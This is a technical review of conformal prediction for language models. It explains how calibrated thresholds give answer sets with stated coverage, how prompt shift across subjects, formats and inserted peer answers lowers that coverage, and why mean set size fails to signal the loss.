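# Conformal answer sets, factuality filters and abstention in language models when the prompts change

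## How conformal calibration works and what it assumes about prompts

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's rough measure of its own confidence into an output with a stated error rate. The user picks the error rate, say 10%, and the system uses a batch of examples with known answers to set how doubtful an answer can be before it is discarded. The guarantee requires only one assumption about the data and holds for any model, even one whose confidence estimates are badly wrong. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the idea to work that Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published in 1998. The commonly used variant, split conformal prediction, comes from a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

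Conformal calibration suits language models because they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. A calibrated threshold can control three kinds of output. An answer set contains the candidate answers that pass the threshold, and the guarantee concerns how often the set includes a correct answer. A filtered response is a longer text from which the system has deleted the claims that look doubtful. An abstention withholds the answer when the model's confidence falls below the threshold.

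The arithmetic is easiest to follow for answer sets, where an error is a set that lacks the correct answer. For other kinds of error, *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) describes a general version, conformal risk control, which caps the average of a chosen loss, provided that the loss never rises when the set grows.

### From calibration prompts to a threshold

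Conformal calibration is simplest when a language model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, because the model assigns a probability to each item on a short list. Most published tests of conformal methods on language models use this format, with small models whose weights are public.

The developer first sets aside calibration prompts, which have known correct answers and were not used to train the model. Each prompt gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the correct answer fits the model's output badly. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05, and a probability of 0.10 gives a score of 0.90.

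The developer then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the target miscoverage, the share of prompts whose answer set may lack a correct answer, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The correct answer to a new prompt is unknown, so the system scores every option as if it were correct and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold.

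With 99 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, an option enters the answer set when one minus its probability is at most 0.70, which means its probability is at least 0.30. If the model gives the four options of a prompt probabilities of 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, the set contains one answer. With 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, it contains two. With 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, it is empty. No set can contain all four options, because four probabilities of at least 0.30 would add up to more than 1.

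On the last prompt, the model is close to guessing, yet its set is the smallest of the three. Angelopoulos and Bates present set size as an indicator of the model's certainty, and often it is, but how well it works depends on the score. They also describe adaptive prediction sets, in which an option's score is its probability plus the probabilities of all the options the model ranks above it. In the version that avoids empty sets, the system adds options from the most likely downwards until their total probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the three prompts above would get two, three and four answers. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simpler score gives the smallest sets on average, but its sets tend to miss the correct answer too often on hard groups of inputs and too rarely on easy ones.

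With a very small calibration set, the procedure is still valid but useless. For eight prompts and α = 0.1, the threshold should be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. The threshold is then infinite by convention, and every option stays in the answer set. With a 90% target, the system needs at least nine calibration prompts before it can discard any option.

### Why the rank of one score gives 90%

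Coverage is the share of prompts whose answer set contains a correct answer. In the example, scoring the correct answer to the new prompt would add a 100th score to the 99 from calibration. If nothing sets the new prompt apart from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order (leaving ties aside). The answer set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when it takes one of the first 90 places. The chance of this is 90 in 100, so coverage is 90%.

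The same counting works for any n and α. Angelopoulos and Bates prove that coverage is at least 1−α and, when scores never tie, at most 1/(n+1) above it. Ties can only raise coverage. The rank formula has a "+1" because the new prompt also takes a place in the order. With ten calibration prompts and a 90% target, the formula gives the tenth score, since the ninth would cover only 9 cases in 11, or 82%.

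This argument does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model gives low probabilities to correct answers in calibration, which raises the threshold and lets more options pass. If the scores were noise, the answer set would be a random selection of options, large enough to reach the target coverage. A coverage figure therefore means little without the set size.

The argument depends entirely on the new example being exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that reordering them all does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, as do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though each of those draws affects the next. Randomly splitting a benchmark into calibration and test halves therefore guarantees exchangeability. Good coverage on such a split confirms that the code is correct, which is how Angelopoulos and Bates use it,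 but it is not evidence about prompts from other sources.

Besides exchangeable data, the guarantee requires the developer to fix the scoring rule without consulting the calibration answers. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data, which voids the guarantee even if the data are exchangeable. A developer who tries several prompt templates and keeps the one that does best on the calibration questions makes the same mistake. Leaked benchmarks cause a related problem. If a language model was trained on the calibration questions but not on its users' questions, the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, are likely to be too low.

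### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over prompts and over draws of the calibration data. It may not hold for a particular user or deployment.

Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the average with two groups of people, and the same problem can arise with prompts. Suppose nine prompts in ten concern general knowledge and their answer sets always contain the correct answer, while one in ten concerns tax law and its answer sets never do. Coverage is 90%, but the system is useless to an accountant with tax questions. Coverage of at least 90% for each individual prompt, called conditional coverage, would be better, but no method can guarantee it in general without further assumptions. A partial remedy, which Campos and colleagues describe under the name Mondrian conformal prediction, is to calibrate a separate threshold for each category of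 prompt. This requires knowing the categories beforehand and having enough labelled prompts in each. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that conditional coverage would also hold under any change in the mix of prompts. When coverage differs between subjects, a change in the mix can push the average below 90%.

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration draws, but a developer calibrates only once, and another 99 prompts from the same source would have given a different threshold and a different coverage. When the prompts are independent draws and the scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur, the coverage of one calibrated threshold follows a known distribution, which is Beta(90, 10) in the worked example. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 101, or about 3 percentage points. Under this distribution,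 46% of thresholds have coverage below 90%, and about one in six have coverage below 87%, even when the source of the prompts stays the same. If the prompts are exchangeable but not independent, the average guarantee still holds, but Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a single threshold is not guaranteed to have coverage near the target.

Coverage varies less when there are more calibration prompts. With 1,000 prompts, its standard deviation falls below 1 percentage point. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly that number because coverage then usually lies between 88% and 92%.

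Experimenters can't observe a threshold's coverage directly, so they estimate it on a finite batch of test prompts, which adds to the noise from calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula gives measured coverage a standard deviation of about 4.2 points with 99 calibration prompts and 100 test prompts. Increasing the test batch to 1,000 reduces this only to 3.1 points, because the calibration noise remains. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution for a finite batch of exchangeable data. With 100 test prompts, a measured coverage of 85% is within normal variation and isn't evidence of shift, while 60% would be very hard to attribute to chance.

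A developer can guard against an unlucky calibration draw by accepting larger answer sets. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) sets out a guarantee with two parameters, the error rate and the chance that the calibration data lead to a higher one. In the worked example, taking the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th lowers the chance that coverage is below 90% from 46% to about 6%. The extra margin covers only sampling noise, and the calculation still assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones.

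### How prompts shift, and two things that can change

Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption for deployed language models. Developers calibrate on a benchmark or on last year's logs, and users can then ask anything. Campos and colleagues call the assumption "unrealistic in many NLP [natural language processing] applications". They also point out that a model generates each word based on the words before it, so the parts of one response are not exchangeable. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, study a case in which the labelled prompts come from one domain and the new prompts from another. The new prompts are then not exchangeable with the labelled ones, so the rank argument fails.

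Prompt shift here means any difference between calibration and deployment prompts in one of four respects.

- Subject: the calibration questions are about history and the users ask about chemistry.
- Language: the calibration questions are in English and the users write in Swahili.
- Difficulty: the calibration questions come from school exams and the deployment questions from professional ones.
- Form: the wording, length or answer format differs, as when four options become ten or the options disappear and the model has to write its own answer.

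Real shifts combine changes in subject, difficulty and form. Moving from school history to medical licensing questions changes the subject and the difficulty, and probably the length of the prompts. Form can also affect the scores regardless of what the model knows about the subject. For example, a model that spreads its probability over ten options will tend to give each one less than it would with four.

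In all four, we can distinguish which prompts arrive from how often the model is right on a given prompt. Statisticians call a change in which inputs arrive *covariate shift*, and a change in the relation between input and correct answer *concept shift*. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patient records. If the hospital starts to admit much older patients, the inputs change but the link between a patient's record and the risk stays the same. If a new microbial strain appears that is especially severe in children, the same record now carries a different risk.

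A surge of tax questions changes which prompts a language model receives. The model is as accurate on each tax question as before, but a subject it is weak in now makes up more of the prompts. When those questions have higher scores than the calibration prompts did, the old threshold is too low for them. An election can instead change the correct answer to a question about who holds some public office, so that the model is wrong where it used to be right, even though the prompt is word for word the same. Replacing the model but keeping the old threshold causes a similar problem, because the calibration scores came from the previous model.

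The distinction between a shift in the inputs and a shift in the model's reliability on the same inputs is less sharp for language models than for patient records, because it depends on what counts as the same prompt. If a prompt is defined as a string of text, a Swahili translation of an English question is a new prompt, so the inputs have shifted. If a prompt is defined by the question's meaning, the prompt is unchanged and the model has become less reliable on it.

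The distinction matters in practice because a developer can detect a change in the mix of prompts without any correct answers, and can in principle reweight the calibration data to allow for it. A pure concept shift leaves the mix of prompts unchanged, so it can't be detected from the prompts alone. In Prinster and colleagues' simulation of the childhood infection, a monitor that receives only the inputs misses the shift, and a second monitor that also receives the true outcomes detects it.

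## What a fixed threshold does when the prompts change

The threshold stays the same after calibration. If the new prompts differ from the calibration prompts, both coverage and set size can change. A developer can count the answers in every set, but needs the correct answers to measure coverage. Set size is not a reliable substitute for that measurement. A model can be less certain about unfamiliar prompts, so its answer sets sometimes grow when coverage is at risk, but the method does not ensure that they will.

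### Coverage depends on one score per prompt, set size on all of them

Let S be the nonconformity score of the correct answer to a deployment prompt, and t the threshold. The answer set contains the correct answer exactly when S is at most t, so

coverage = Q(S ≤ t),

where Q is the probability over deployment prompts and their correct answers. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, write coverage this way and note that every kind of shift acts on it through the distribution of scores. A new subject that leaves the distribution of S unchanged costs no coverage. If the shift lifts S above the threshold on 20% of prompts that used to be below it, and moves none the other way, coverage falls by 20 percentage points.

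Mean set size has a similar formula, but it uses the scores of all the options. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) point out in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that it equals the sum of each option's probability of entering the set. Calculating this sum does not require knowing which option is correct.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 four-option prompts in each of two deployments and always gives the options probabilities of 0.85, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03. If the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30, as in the earlier example, every set contains one answer. If the top option is correct 900 times in the first deployment and 500 times in the second, coverage falls from 90% to 50%. Set sizes, average confidence and any other statistic that a developer could compute from the model's outputs are the same in both deployments. Under a pure concept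 shift, even the prompts could be the same.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general result of this kind for accuracy, which equals the coverage of a set that always contains only the top option. Even a developer with complete knowledge of the labelled source data and the deployment inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and correct answers.

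Their example uses an ordinary shift between two classes. The inputs of each class follow a bell curve, and in deployment the two curves mix in new proportions. One explanation is that the classes have changed in frequency while the inputs within each class are distributed as before. Another is covariate shift, in which the chance of each answer, given the input, has stayed the same. Both explanations fit the new inputs perfectly, but they imply different error rates for the same classifier. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a similar problem in training. When two candidate deployments differ only in how their data are labelled, a learner cannot determine which one it faces, however much labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data it has.

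A further assumption, if true, can determine coverage. For example, if the model's probabilities match how often its options are correct in deployment, coverage equals the average total probability of the options in the sets. That average is 85% in both deployments above, but the true coverage was 90% and 50%. Garg and colleagues caution that deep networks whose probabilities match frequencies in one domain seldom keep that property in a new one.

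Unlabelled prompts still limit what coverage can be. Correia and Louizos observe that in classification the system computes a score for every option, so the correct answer's unknown score must lie between the lowest and the highest. At a fixed threshold, coverage therefore can't exceed the share of prompts with a non-empty set, or fall below the share whose set contains every option. These limits may be far apart. For example, if there are four options and the system keeps those with a probability of at least 0.30, no set can contain all four, so the lower limit is zero.

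### How far coverage can fall

The formula for coverage also gives a limit on the damage in terms of how much the scores have shifted. Let P be the probability over the calibration source, as Q is over deployment. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions of S is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV = the maximum, over all sets A of scores, of |P(S in A) − Q(S in A)|.

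The total variation distance between two score distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no scores in common. If the scores take finitely many values, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two distributions give each value.

"S is at most t" is one of the events in the definition, so its probability can't differ by more than TV between the two distributions:

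P(S ≤ t) − Q(S ≤ t) ≤ TV, and therefore Q(S ≤ t) ≥ P(S ≤ t) − TV.

The term P(S ≤ t) is the threshold's coverage on the calibration source. Averaged over calibration draws, it is at least 1−α, so average coverage in deployment is at least 1−α−TV. This step requires the deployment prompt to be independent of the calibration data, so that we can treat t as fixed when the new prompt arrives.

To illustrate the bound, we divide the scores into three bands: up to 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.70, and above 0.70. In calibration, 60% of correct answers have scores in the lowest band, 30% in the middle and 10% in the highest, so a threshold of 0.70 gives 90% coverage. In deployment, the shares become 45%, 30% and 25%. If the distribution of scores within each band is unchanged, the distance is half of 0.15 + 0 + 0.15, or 0.15. Coverage falls to 75%, the lowest value the bound allows.

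If the shares had become 45%, 45% and 10%, the distance would also be 0.15, but coverage would still be 90% because all the movement was below the threshold. A shift towards easier prompts could produce the same distance and raise coverage, so the bound gives only an upper limit on the loss.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) defines the coverage gap as the difference between the two cumulative curves at the threshold. These curves give the share of scores at or below each value. The gap can't exceed the largest difference between the curves at any value, which is called the Kolmogorov (or Kolmogorov–Smirnov) distance. This limit is at least as tight as the total variation distance because it considers only events of the form "at most x". *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives a coverage guarantee from the Kolmogorov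 distance for independent scores and finds it generally tighter than the total variation version.

A developer could also measure the total variation distance between the old and new prompts and answers, instead of between their scores, but this gives a weaker bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the fact that computing scores can't increase this distance, though it can reduce it. For example, two subjects may share almost no vocabulary and still produce similar scores.

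*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated language-model classifiers to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails as phishing or spam. The same argument applies to false alarms as to missed answers, so the false-alarm rate is at most α plus the total variation distance. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model, flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection when its threshold was calibrated on emails from the company Enron, compared with 1.1% when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% in both directions.

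A simple text classifier could identify an email's source 97.7% of the time in the full corpus, so a bound based on the emails' text would probably have been too loose to use. Yet the worst false-alarm rate was only about one point above the target. The setting is narrow, however, because the task is yes-or-no and the target rate is very low.

S is the score of the correct answer, so a developer can't calculate any of these distances in deployment without correct answers. Lin and colleagues make this point about the total variation distance for language models. The bound is useful for reasoning about a shift, but a log of prompts and outputs isn't enough to calculate it.

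### Four prompts with the same cut-off

The four prompts below show how set size and coverage can change separately when the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

| Prompt | Option probabilities | Correct option | Set size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | One of the top two | 2 | Covered |
| Confident | 0.85, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 | Not the top one | 1 | Missed |
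| Hesitant | 0.45, 0.32, 0.13, 0.10 | The top one | 2 | Covered |
| Flat | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | Any | 0 | Missed |

On the confident prompt, the user receives a single wrong answer. The user also receives a single answer when the model is right, so the error goes unnoticed until someone checks. If a shift turned many correct confident answers into wrong ones, the recorded set sizes would not change.

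On the hesitant prompt, the set is larger but contains the correct answer. Suppose a workload moved from confident prompts, where the top option was correct nine times in ten, to hesitant prompts, where it was always correct. Mean set size would rise from 1 to 2, and coverage would rise from 90% to 100%. A developer who took larger sets as a sign of trouble would raise a false alarm. The split prompt's set also has two answers, and it would still have two if the correct answer were the third option, which is outside the set.

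The flat prompt's empty set causes a different problem by lowering the mean set size. In a workload of 500 split prompts and 500 flat ones, the mean is (500 × 2 + 500 × 0) / 1,000 = 1, the same as for 1,000 confident prompts. Even if the set for every split prompt contains the correct answer, coverage is only 50%.

Here the developer could have found the problem without knowing any of the correct answers. Half the sets are empty, and an empty set is always a miss, so coverage can't exceed 50%. An alarm that tracks only mean set size would not detect this. Counting the sets with zero, one, two or three answers would distinguish the mixed workload from the confident one, but it would not distinguish a confident workload with 90% coverage from one with 50%.

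Empty sets are a consequence of keeping sets small. Sadinle and colleagues proved that, if the true probability of each option is known, a single probability cut-off gives the smallest mean set size for a given coverage. To reach 90% coverage with as few answers as possible, a system should add the options with the highest probabilities first, whichever prompt they belong to. An answer added to the flat prompt has at most a 28% chance of being correct, compared with 40% and 35% for the two on the split prompt. If the system can reach its target without answers from the flat prompt, it keeps the mean set size lowest by leaving that set empty. Sadinle and colleagues found that empty sets arise especially when the required coverage is low or the classes are easy to separate. They can also arise with anomalous inputs that fit none of the classes.

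Sadinle and colleagues offer two remedies for empty sets. The simpler one fills each empty set with the answer of an ordinary classifier, such as the model's top option. This cannot lower coverage, but the flat prompt then has one answer, like a confident prompt, so the developer loses the only sign in the record of set sizes that a set was certain to miss the correct answer. The other remedy gradually lowers the cut-offs until no set is empty, adding as little as possible to the mean set size. Sadinle and colleagues prefer it when the aim is to identify ambiguous cases, since it can give several answers where the simpler method gives one.

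Experiments on image classifiers show the same separation between set size and coverage. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrated a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a coverage target of 80%. They kept the threshold fixed while making the test images progressively noisier and changing their contrast, brightness and position. Their score compares the correct class with its strongest competitor, but the system applies one threshold to every image, as in the four prompts above.

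| Shift level on CIFAR-10 | Coverage | Mean set size | Mean set size needed for about 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 51.5% | 0.86 | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 0.83 | 5.06 |

The last column comes from a threshold calibrated on labelled images with the same shift. At the highest level, the sets would have had to be about six times as large, but they had shrunk slightly as coverage collapsed. A mean set size of 0.83 implies that at least 17% of the sets were empty, though coverage could still have been as high as 83%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, mean set size increased from 4.5 to 5.0 as coverage fell from 75% to 56%. Restoring coverage to 80% then took 17 classes per set.

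In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calibrated a plain probability cut-off on ordinary photographs from the image collection ImageNet, with a target of 90% coverage. They then tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures, and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. Mean set size was 3.4 on both, but coverage was 50% on ImageNet-R and 3% on ImageNet-A. Kasa and colleagues consider this a defect, because users expect larger sets to mean greater uncertainty, yet set size varied little while coverage varied a lot. Classifying images into many classes is very different from answering four-option questions with a language model, so the sizes of these losses don't carry over, but the rule that forms the sets is the same.

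### When the score adds up probabilities instead

Part of the problem comes from comparing each option's probability with a single cut-off. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, object that this treats easy inputs, where one option has nearly all the probability, the same as hard ones, where the options are almost equally likely. In their simulations with ten classes, a single cut-off left coverage well below 90% on the worst-covered group of inputs, even when the method used the true class probabilities.

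Their alternative is the cumulative score used in adaptive prediction sets (APS), which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold. The version without randomness always keeps the top option, so no set is empty.

The top two options of the flat prompt add up to 0.54, below an illustrative threshold of 0.70. The third brings the total to 0.78, so the set has three answers, whereas the plain cut-off left none. The split and hesitant prompts each keep two answers (totals of 0.75 and 0.77), and the confident prompt keeps one (0.85). The equal mix of split and flat prompts now has a mean set size of 2.5, clearly different from the mean of 1 for a confident workload. In practice, calibration would give the cumulative score its own threshold, which need not be 0.70.

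Under APS, flatter distributions lead to larger sets, as most people would expect from a measure of uncertainty. But the confident prompt's set still contains one wrong answer, because the cumulative score also depends only on the model's probabilities.

Many implementations of APS include a random element, which makes empty sets possible again where they might not be expected. An option's score is then the total probability of the options ranked above it plus a random fraction of its own probability (*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2025). This lets coverage match the target exactly instead of exceeding it.

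Under randomised APS with a threshold of 0.70, the top option of the confident prompt has a score between 0 and 0.85. The score exceeds the threshold, leaving the set empty, with a probability of 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. The flat prompt can't have an empty set, and gets three answers two times in three and two answers otherwise. An empty set therefore indicates a flat distribution under the plain cut-off but a confident one under randomised APS, so a count of empty sets means little unless the developer knows which score produced it.

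Kasa and colleagues also tested an uncalibrated rule that adds classes until their probabilities sum to at least 0.90. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected dataset of ordinary photographs, the sets averaged 11.7 classes and coverage was 88%. On ImageNet-A, they averaged 12.7 classes, but coverage was 14%. The sets were largest on ImageNet-R, averaging 20.9 classes with 69% coverage. Someone judging by set size alone would have thought the rule failed worst on ImageNet-R and worked almost as well on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet-V2.

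## Answer sets for multiple-choice questions when the subject changes

The image experiments don't measure how much coverage a language model loses when its users ask about a different subject. Researchers have studied this mainly with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy to accounting. They calibrate the threshold on one subject, then measure coverage on another with the same threshold. The reported losses range from a few percentage points to more than fifty.

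### Reading option probabilities from a model

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. For every possible next token, it computes a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. To score a question with four options, the experimenter ends the prompt just before the answer letter and takes the logits z of the tokens A, B, C and D. The softmax function then turns these into probabilities:

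p(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)],

and likewise for the other letters. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The four probabilities always add up to 1, even if the model gave most of its probability to some other token, such as the first word of an explanation.

The result depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the question. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) placed one solved example before each question, repeated this with ten different examples, and averaged the probabilities. Their prompts also told the model that it was the world's best expert in the question's subject, so changing the subject also changed the instructions.

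If a provider doesn't reveal logits, an experimenter can ask the model the same question many times, with randomness switched on, and use the share of samples that name each option instead. In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 20 samples for questions with four options and 50 for questions with ten. If 30 of 50 samples name option C, its frequency is 0.60 and its nonconformity score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

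An option that never appears in the samples has a frequency of zero, whether the model gives it a low probability or none. Drawing more samples would not always help, because Wang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If a wrong option has a probability of 0.92, sampling will never produce the correct answer.

### From one MMLU subject to another

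Kumar and colleagues ran an early cross-subject test with LLaMA-13B, an open model from 2023 that is now several generations old. They used 16 MMLU subjects, a plain probability cut-off and a coverage target of 90%, and averaged their results over 100 random splits of the questions. When calibration and test questions came from the same subject, coverage was close to 90%. A threshold calibrated on high school computer science gave about 83% coverage on business ethics. Coverage fell less when thresholds were transferred between clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology, which are related subjects on which the model also had similar accuracy.

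This pair alone is weak evidence. By Wang and colleagues' count, MMLU has 100 questions on each of the two subjects, so measured coverage would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Averaging over random splits doesn't remove this noise, because every split draws on the same questions. Kumar and colleagues also picked the pair as an example from 240 possible pairs, and even without a shift, a few of those would probably fall short by 7 points.

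Kumar and colleagues report set sizes only for matched subjects, but those figures allow a rough estimate for the mismatched pair. With its own threshold, business ethics had sets averaging 3.4 of the four options at a 90% target and 2.8 at an 80% target. Raising the threshold can only increase coverage and set size, so the sets with 83% coverage probably averaged about three options. The sets for high school computer science averaged 3.2, so a developer comparing the two averages would have seen little change, perhaps a slight decrease.

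Lin and colleagues ran a much larger test as the baseline for a method that reweights the calibration data. They tested 16 open models from nine families, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen, on a version of MMLU with 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on each subject and tested on every other one, which gave 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs. The dataset has about 10,000 questions, or nearly 600 per subject on average, which reduces the standard deviation due to chance to less than 2 points.

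Every model had subject pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models had median coverage below it. With so many questions per subject, chance can't explain the large shortfalls. Some subject pairs also fell short with a cumulative score, according to the appendix.

The design of the test keeps the medians near 90%, so they are less informative than they seem. If computer science has a lower threshold than business ethics, using that threshold on business ethics keeps no more options than the subject's own threshold would, so coverage is at most about 90%. Using the higher business ethics threshold on computer science gives coverage of at least 90%.

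So if each subject's full set of questions serves for both calibration and testing, calibrating on one subject and testing on another gives coverage at or above the target in one direction and, unless the two thresholds coincide, at or below it in the other, apart from rounding. The median would be close to 90% even if coverage in the failing direction were far below the target, so the lowest coverages are better evidence of the damage. In a deployment where the developer calibrates on easy questions and the users ask hard ones, only the failing direction matters.

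This argument also implies that, in the direction where coverage fails, the sets are never larger than those the test subject's own threshold would have produced. They can still be larger than the calibration subject's sets, which are the only ones a developer can compare them with. Lin and colleagues plot set sizes for each model and observe that more accurate models have smaller sets. They don't tabulate coverage by subject pair or analyse whether the pairs that lost the most coverage had larger or smaller sets.

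### Psychology as calibration data for mathematics

Wang and colleagues report the largest loss of coverage, using MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. They tested 14 disciplines with at most 500 questions each, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and option frequencies from 50 samples. Their target miscoverage was 0.28, so the sets should have contained the correct answer for 72% of questions. When they calibrated on psychology, the sets contained the correct answer for only 17% of mathematics questions, a miscoverage of 0.83. Coverage also fell short of the target in most of the other disciplines.

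The target was this loose because Wang and colleagues built their answer sets only from options that appeared among the samples. Even a threshold that keeps every sampled option misses the correct answer when the model never produced it. They define the lowest miscoverage that a calibration set can support as

α_min = N × L / (N + 1),

where N is the number of calibration questions and L is the share of them whose correct answer never appeared. If the correct answer is missing for 136 of 500 questions, the minimum is 136/501, or about 0.27. The formula also counts the new question and assumes the most favourable case, in which its correct answer did appear.

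Wang and colleagues calculated this minimum for every discipline and set a common target of 0.28, just above the largest value, 0.2723, so every discipline could supply calibration data. The target therefore reflects the discipline with the most missing answers, and psychology alone might have supported a much lower one. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the minimum ranged from 0.015 in psychology to 0.164 in chemistry. A developer who wants a target below the minimum has to add options that the model never produced. There are no samples to rank these options, so the developer has to return the whole list for some questions.

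The absence of the correct answer from the samples explains only a small part of the failure in mathematics. The minimum for mathematics was at most 0.2723, so the samples included the correct answer for at least about 73% of the questions, but the answer sets contained it for only 17%. For more than half of the mathematics questions, the model therefore produced the correct answer at least once, but the threshold from psychology excluded it.

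With psychology or biology as calibration data, mean set size in other disciplines fell below 1, so many of the sets were empty. A system with a mean below 1 can still meet a 72% target if the model's preferred answer is correct more than 72% of the time. To recognise a change, a developer would need the mean set size for psychology questions under the same threshold. The matrix of results doesn't include it, because Wang and colleagues filled in the matched cells by hand, with a miscoverage of 0.28 and a set size of 1. The sets were clearly too small for the new disciplines, but readers can't work out from the matrix how much they shrank.

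Because of the same gap, the matrix has no measured control for coverage. Separate tests on health and economics partly make up for this. With matched calibration data, probabilities from logits and a target miscoverage of 0.30, the same Llama model averaged 0.29 in health and 0.30 in economics. The standard deviation across random splits was less than 5 percentage points, much smaller than the 55-point excess miscoverage in mathematics.

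Wang and colleagues attribute such losses of coverage to a model's uneven ability across subjects. A model that is strong in health and weak in mathematics gives correct answers lower nonconformity scores in health, so a threshold set on health questions is too strict for mathematics. They expect a model with broad knowledge of both subjects to have similar scores in each, but they tested only open models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still had large losses. At a target miscoverage of 0.20, a threshold set on biology questions gave a miscoverage of 0.56 in chemistry, and mean set size again fell below 1 in several disciplines.

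The answer format may have widened the gap. Wang and colleagues limited each answer to a single token, so the model had to choose an option without writing out its reasoning. This is probably a greater handicap in mathematics than in psychology. Scores in the two subjects might be closer if the model could reason before answering, but these experiments don't test that.

### The same question with other agents' answers in the prompt

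Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same and only the inference configuration (the settings for running a trained model) changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four benchmarks under 12 inference configurations. When calibration and testing used the same configuration, mean coverage was 90.2% at a 90% target, but this validity did not carry over from one configuration to another.

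Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, changed the form of the prompt by adding answers from other agents. They calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions the models answered alone. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Each model then received the same questions with six invented lines in which named speakers gave answers, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)."

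Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when all six speakers gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or were all correct. With a 95% target, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 86.4%. With a 99% target, coverage did not fall, but the threshold was so loose that the sets excluded almost no answer options.

Hu and Su counted how many scores crossed the threshold in each direction. In the first of their three runs, wrong speakers pushed the correct answer out of the set in 19.8% of cases and brought it in for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points. The loss of coverage depended on how confident the models had been on their own. When the four models' probabilities were averaged, coverage fell by 40 points on the tenth of questions whose correct answers had been just likely enough to enter the set, and by less than 3 points on the most confident 30%.

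The main result uses a single threshold for all four models. The table below gives each model its own threshold, still with a 90% target.

| Model | Share of answers that flipped to match the speakers | Mean change in the correct answer's probability | Coverage with unanimous wrong speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | −0.15 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | −0.23 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | −0.38 | 72% |
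| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | −0.75 | 61% |

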